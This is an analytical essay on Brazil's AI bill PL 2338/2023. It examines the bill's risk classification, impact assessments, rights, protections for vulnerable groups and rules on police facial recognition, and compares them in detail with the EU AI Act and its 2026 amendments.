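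A rebuttable presumption would defeat the purpose of listing prohibited uses. If a ban marks a right that is not negotiable, a company cannot be allowed to argue for an exception. CIPL is right that AI applications depend heavily on context, but the drafters can account for this by writing narrow bans, as they did with the conditions on police facial recognition.

Data Privacy Brasil proposes an open list with criteria for updating it. This would let regulators add a dangerous use that the drafters missed, but a harmless product within a listed field would still be presumed high-risk. A law could therefore combine an open list with a way to exempt harmless uses. The Senate text already comes close, because Article 16 allows sector regulators to publish lists of uses that are not high-risk within the areas covered by Article 14. A health regulator could exempt literature tools as a group,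 after the required public participation. This seems better than letting each company rebut the presumption, because although it would be slower, it would treat competitors alike and give patients a chance to object.

### Who judges the risk

If regulators make these decisions, it matters who can influence them. Bioni and colleagues warn that risk regulation can become technocratic, with companies and officials deciding between themselves what dangers the public should accept. They prefer the model of Brazilian environmental law, in which civil society representatives sit on councils that can make rules, and members of the public can speak at hearings held as part of environmental impact studies. If the government wants to build a road beside a forest, for example, the people who live there can learn about the plan and try to change it. The researchers call this procedural justice, which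 requires a fair process as well as a fair outcome.

They think the 2023 text moves in this direction but want stronger rules on public participation in assessing, classifying and managing risks. As part of the same argument, they object that the text leaves work and the environment out of the express framework for impact assessments. Brazilian law recognises "diffuse" rights, which belong to an indeterminate group of people and cannot be divided among them. A right to explanation helps a worker understand a dismissal, but it does much less about software that sets an exhausting pace for a whole warehouse, or about a system's environmental harm. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which the researchers use for comparison, includes labour rights and the environment in its impact assessments.

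CAHAI, a Council of Europe committee, proposed that human rights assessments of AI identify possible violations without balancing them against benefits. Officials would weigh the benefits later, when deciding whether to use the system, and any restriction of rights would still have to be necessary and proportionate. PL 2338/2023 instead assesses risks and benefits together, an approach that CIPL supports and Data Privacy Brasil's 2025 proposal keeps. Identifying violations first is safer for the people affected, because a company writing its own assessment could otherwise use a large commercial benefit to excuse a violation before anyone else had examined it.

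### The September 2025 proposals

Data Privacy Brasil proposes an explicit right to participate in preliminary assessments and algorithmic impact assessments. Assessors would have to consider the interests of affected people, including any objections to using the system at all. Civil-society organisations could exercise the right on behalf of a group, which matters because few people have the time or knowledge to examine a technical assessment on their own.

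However, the proposal would put the new right in Article 6, which covers only people affected by high-risk systems. A company whose preliminary assessment classed its product as low-risk could therefore argue that nobody had a right to take part in that decision. Moving the right to Article 5 would solve this problem, perhaps with a lighter procedure for simple products.

The organisation also wants the law to set a minimum method for impact assessments. A new Article 25-B would require four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, reducing them, and monitoring. The written record would cover known and reasonably expected risks, benefits, the number of people potentially affected, how the system works, and the results of tests, especially tests for discrimination. Bioni and colleagues found the same four stages in Article 24 of the 2023 text, so the proposal would largely restore an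 earlier rule.

Data Privacy Brasil gives practical reasons for the change. If every sector regulator had to write its own method first, enforcement would start late and at different times in different industries. Suppliers acting in good faith might also choose an inadequate method and be penalized for it. This is a strong argument for a common minimum, but it does not show that sector regulators should be barred from adding to it, since an assessment of a surgical robot needs some questions that an assessment of hiring software does not.

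For the high-risk class, the submission's chapter on risk classification would only add a duty for sector regulators to provide ways of correcting data that is biased, incorrect or could cause discrimination. The chapter does not include Coalizão Direitos na Rede's request to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again, even though the proposed right to participate would mean little if a company could skip that assessment.

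### Children and other vulnerable groups

The proposed definition of "vulnerable group" names children and adolescents, older people and people with disabilities as examples. Data Privacy Brasil argues that members of such groups may be less able to assess risks, recognise manipulation or respond to unfair automated decisions. Impact assessments for high-risk systems would have to identify specific dangers to these groups, which would be invited to take part.

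The definition would also clarify a duty that already applies at every level of risk. Under Article 5 of the Senate text, systems intended for vulnerable groups must be transparent, use language suited to the users' age and cognitive capacity, and serve the groups' best interests. The last requirement resembles the principle of the child's best interests, which Meira and her co-authors discussed in their 2022 report on children's data. With the definition, the maker of a homework app for ten-year-olds could not easily claim that the duty did not apply.

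A general chatbot is a harder case, because millions of children may use it even if its supplier never intended it for them. According to the submission, chatbots that imitate people may be especially harmful to children and adolescents, whose judgement is still developing. The proposed right against manipulation would protect them whatever the supplier intended, but the duty to use suitable language and serve their best interests might not apply to a product intended for adults. Extending that duty to systems that children are likely to use would cover these chatbots.

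The definition of vulnerable groups is also so broad that its social, ethnic-racial and economic criteria could cover much of Brazil's population. That is reasonable in a rule against discrimination, but a company that has to invite vulnerable groups to an assessment needs to know which ones. The bill or a later regulation would need to set criteria for choosing them. Otherwise, companies could pick the organisations least likely to object.

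## How does the bill's classification differ from the EU AI Act's?

Data Privacy Brasil published its comparative study in 2023, before the EU had an AI law, so Bioni and colleagues compared the bill's 2023 text with three drafts of the AI Act, namely the Commission's original proposal, the Council's version and the Parliament's version of June 2023. The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

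The general comparison still holds for the final Act, which, like the bill, prohibits some uses of AI, regulates others as high-risk and leaves the rest with few duties or none. Both also have a high-risk list with criteria for updating it, and a public database of high-risk systems. But the researchers often relied on the Parliament's version, which was the strictest, and the final Act left out some of its provisions. The Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces outright and to require a fundamental rights assessment for every high-risk system. The final Act allows exceptions to the ban and requires the assessment mainly from public services, lenders and some insurers.

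| | EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Includes social scoring by anyone, and emotion recognition at work and school | Includes social scoring by public authorities, and autonomous weapons |
| High-risk uses | Eight areas in Annex III, plus safety components of regulated products | Twelve uses in Article 14 |
| Systems with a minor role | General exemption in Article 6(3) | Limits within individual entries; regulators can list exempt uses |
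| Updating the high-risk list | The Commission, within the eight areas | The coordinating authority and sector regulators |
| Main check | Conformity assessment | Algorithmic impact assessment |
| Individual rights | Complaint and explanation | A chapter of rights, some only for high-risk systems |

### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The bill and the EU AI Act both prohibit harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and predicting crime from someone's personality. The European bans are often broader. The EU bans social scoring by companies as well as governments, whereas Campos Thomaz describes the Brazilian ban as covering classification by public authorities. The EU bans manipulative systems that have either a harmful purpose or a harmful effect. The bill's 2023 text did the same, but the Senate text requires a harmful purpose.

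The EU AI Act bans three practices that are not on the Senate's list of bans: collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions, and recognising emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera used to assess from pupils' faces whether they are paying attention would be illegal in the EU but only high-risk in Brazil.

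The high-risk lists are more alike. The EU's Annex III covers biometrics, infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and democratic processes, and most of the Brazilian entries fit under one of these headings. But the EU also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain products that already need an independent safety check, such as lifts or medical devices. The Brazilian bill has no equivalent general rule and lists medical aids and autonomous vehicles directly. Annex III also includes credit scoring, which Brazil's Senate removed from the bill, and systems intended to influence elections.

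Neither list includes the recommender systems of social media companies. Mendes and Kira (2023) explain in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* that the EU left these systems out because its Digital Services Act already covered the systemic risks of large platforms. Brazil had no comparable law, and its main platform bill had stalled, so copying the European list on this point would give Brazilians less protection than Europeans have.

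### Exemptions and updates

Under Article 6(3) of the EU Act, a system used in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must meet a condition such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already completed, or preparing material for a later assessment. A program that puts job applications into a standard format could qualify, but one that profiles the applicants could not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must record its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request.

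The Senate text's narrower entries and the sector regulators' lists of exempt uses are partial equivalents of the EU exemption and would cover many of the same minor tools. But the entries as Zanatta and Rielli summarise them include no general rule on profiling, and because the preliminary assessment is voluntary, a company need not record why it thinks its product is exempt. The EU exemption is broader, but it is easier to check whether companies have used it honestly. It is also closer than the Senate text to the rebuttable presumption that CIPL wanted.

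Bioni and colleagues noted that the Commission's draft allowed a high-risk use to be added only if it fell within one of the eight areas and was at least as risky as the uses already listed. The final Act keeps both conditions, so the Commission can add another kind of hiring software but cannot create a ninth area. Brazilian regulators would have more freedom. The 2023 text even let the authority add prohibited uses, which in the EU requires new legislation.

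### Product safety and effects on people

The EU Act builds on product-safety law. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, prepare technical documents and complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

The Brazilian impact assessment looks at how a system affects people's rights. A hiring program, for example, might meet every technical standard and still put older applicants at a disadvantage in a particular company. Risk management under the EU Act also covers fundamental rights, but the Act's separate rights assessment applies only to some of the organisations that use high-risk systems. A private employer outside public services would usually not have to carry one out. The Senate text requires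 an impact assessment for every high-risk system, so it differs more clearly from the final EU law than from the European Parliament's draft.

The difference in individual rights has become smaller. In December 2023, Mendes and Kira considered the bill's rights, and the ways of enforcing them, a notable distinction from the EU Act. At the time, the bill gave everyone affected by AI a right to an explanation, but the Senate later limited this right to high-risk systems. The final EU Act lets people complain to an authority and, for most uses in Annex III, demand an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. Someone refused a loan because of an AI-generated credit score would have a right to an explanation under the EU Act but not under the Senate text.

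The Senate text still gives people broader rights to contest decisions and obtain human review. It grants these rights to people affected by any high-risk system, while the EU leaves them mainly to data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means. Mendes and Kira report that an earlier version, proposed by Senator Marcos Pontes in December 2023, left out the chapter on rights and the impact assessment.

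### Police use of facial recognition

Bioni and colleagues distinguish between a ban on remote biometric identification and a moratorium. People who want a ban argue that no benefit can justify violating rights such as non-discrimination. A moratorium prohibits the technology for a period or in certain circumstances, until it improves or effective safeguards exist. The researchers call the 2023 text a moratorium because police would have to wait for a specific law before using the technology. That law would have to require an official to review each match before anyone acted on it.

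They also infer that this rule would prohibit predictive policing, because it allows biometric identification only in individual criminal cases. That inference seems too broad, because software can predict where crimes will happen without biometric identification, and the bill listed assessments of a person's risk of offending as high-risk, not prohibited.

The researchers contrasted the European Parliament's ban with the Council's list of exceptions, and the final Act is closer to the Council's position. Police may use live identification in public spaces to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can begin first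 and request approval within 24 hours. By the researchers' definition, the EU now has a moratorium too, which each member state can lift for its own police.

The Senate text drops the requirement for a separate law. Article 13 prohibits live remote identification in public spaces, with exceptions. With a judge's authorisation, police may use it in criminal investigations, except for minor offences, if they cannot obtain the evidence in another way. They may also use it to search for victims and missing people, respond to serious threats to life, catch people in the act of crimes carrying more than two years in prison, recapture fugitives and enforce arrest warrants. The exception for warrants is particularly broad because a camera used to find wanted people has to scan everyone who walks past.

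The bill also differs from the EU AI Act on recorded footage. The EU treats identifying people from recordings as high-risk and generally requires police to obtain authorisation when they use it to search for a suspect. The bill's 2023 text listed all biometric identification as high-risk, but the biometric entry in the Senate's version covers only emotion recognition. A police search of old recordings might fall under the entry on analysing large datasets. Otherwise, it would probably carry only the basic duties.

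Digital-rights groups opposed police facial recognition throughout this period. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other groups, including a criminal justice network, sent Gomes joint comments on his preliminary text in May of that year. Before the Senate vote, André Fernandes, a member of the coalition, told Brasil de Fato that using the technology for public security was especially dangerous. Mendes and Kira report that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were black. The figure shows that these arrests mostly affected black people, but it does not measure how often the software was wrong.

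The rules may become looser still, as Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur, has proposed relaxing the restrictions in public spaces. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) criticises the proposal, which the organisation and its allies consider unconstitutional. They want stronger regulatory mechanisms.

Congress is considering a separate bill on facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential public services. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023), the bill had come from the Chamber and was awaiting referral in the Senate on 1 September 2026. Under the 2023 text of PL 2338, such a law might have ended the moratorium if it met the conditions on proportionality and review, but under the Senate text police would not have to wait for it.

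### Discrimination and participation

Bioni and colleagues argue that Brazil should not import foreign rules uncritically, and that the 2023 text avoids doing so. Their main evidence is how the text treats discrimination. It takes its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has had the status of a constitutional amendment in Brazil since 2022.

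The bill, as translated in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), defines discrimination to include any distinction whose "purpose or effect" is to restrict someone's equal enjoyment of rights because of characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. Suppose a hiring program favours applicants who live near the office. If most of the nearby residents are white, the program could discriminate against black applicants even though it never considers race, and the company would have to justify the preference. Article 12 prohibits systems that may lead to such discrimination, whatever their risk class, but allows justified differences in treatment. The researchers give racial quotas as an example.

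EU equality law has prohibited indirect discrimination for decades, and the AI Act relies on that law instead of defining the term itself. Brazil's AI bill contains its own definition and attaches a right to it, so a rejected applicant could invoke a single law against both the discrimination and the company's failure to assess it.

The 2023 text also provides for affected groups to take part in impact assessments, while the final EU Act only encourages organisations, in its non-binding introduction, to involve them where appropriate. But Article 26 of the Brazilian bill requires companies to publish a description of the participation "if any", which suggests that a private company could complete an assessment without consulting anyone.

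### The dispute over copying Europe

Pedro Ramos, a law professor and partner in a firm that advises technology companies, criticizes the bill's model as extremely similar to the EU's. In RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, written after the Senate created its temporary committee in August 2023, he praises the jurists' technical work and their provisions on excessive risk, but says they gave little thought to the model's consequences in Brazil. He argues that European action against large technology companies is partly geopolitical, and that Brazil could become a guinea pig for untested rules. He adds that detailed obligations might even help the largest companies, which can best afford to comply.

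In 2023 Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur of the commission of jurists, and Kira replied that the bill was not a legal transplant, mainly because of its individual rights. In 2025 Bioni, Mendes and Almeida argued in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* that the Senate text was in no way a copy, pointing out that senators considered four substitute versions after several public hearings. In their view, Europe chose long, prescriptive rules and centralised supervision, while Brazil chose more flexible rules and relies on existing sector regulators. They also reject deregulation, which they associate with Texas and with a state law in Goiás that focuses on the rights of AI developers.

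Their reply is stronger on institutions than on classification. Ramos had criticised the 2023 text for giving too much power to a central authority, and the Senate later changed that. But the lists still draw heavily on Europe's. The entry on police analysis of large datasets follows the Commission's 2021 proposal almost phrase for phrase, and the Senate kept it even though the EU dropped it from its final list. This is hard to explain except as borrowing, although it also shows that Brazil did not simply follow later European changes.

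The claim that Brazil regulates mainly after the event is also doubtful. The Senate text requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, and in 2023 Bioni and colleagues valued such assessments because they identify risks before a product reaches the public. European supervision is also less centralised than the article suggests, since national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

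Mendes and Bioni worked on the original draft, and Ramos has clients in the industry, so both sides have a stake in the debate. Ramos is largely right about the lists, and Mendes is right that the chapter on rights was distinctive. The Senate kept most of the borrowed classification but cut back the rights, so the bill may have become less original in the part its defenders valued most.

The two sides agree that Brazil should look beyond Europe and the United States. Ramos suggests consulting countries such as India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Bioni and colleagues acknowledge that most of their comparisons come from the global north or international organisations, and say they want to do further research with researchers elsewhere.

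### What the European delay changes

The EU has since amended its Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

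The amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Brazil's Senate had voted to ban systems for producing such material two years earlier, but its list does not specifically ban nudification apps that target adults.

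The postponement supports part of Ramos's argument. More than three years after he called the European rules untested, nobody has yet had to comply with the main duties for high-risk systems, so Brazil cannot learn from their results. The postponement also weakens the case for passing the bill quickly to keep up with Europe, since a Brazilian company selling hiring software in the EU has until December 2027 to meet the European requirements.

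But delaying rules does not repeal them, and Brazil has its own reasons to regulate systems that its employers and police already use. If the Chamber wants to make trade easier, it could match European definitions and documentation where they suit Brazil, without adopting the same deadlines or omissions. This would fit what Data Privacy Brasil calls regulatory interoperability, in which laws differ but share enough basic elements to work together. Credit scoring would be a sensible place to align, because returning it to the high-risk list would bring the bill closer to the EU Act and restore rejected borrowers' right to an explanation.
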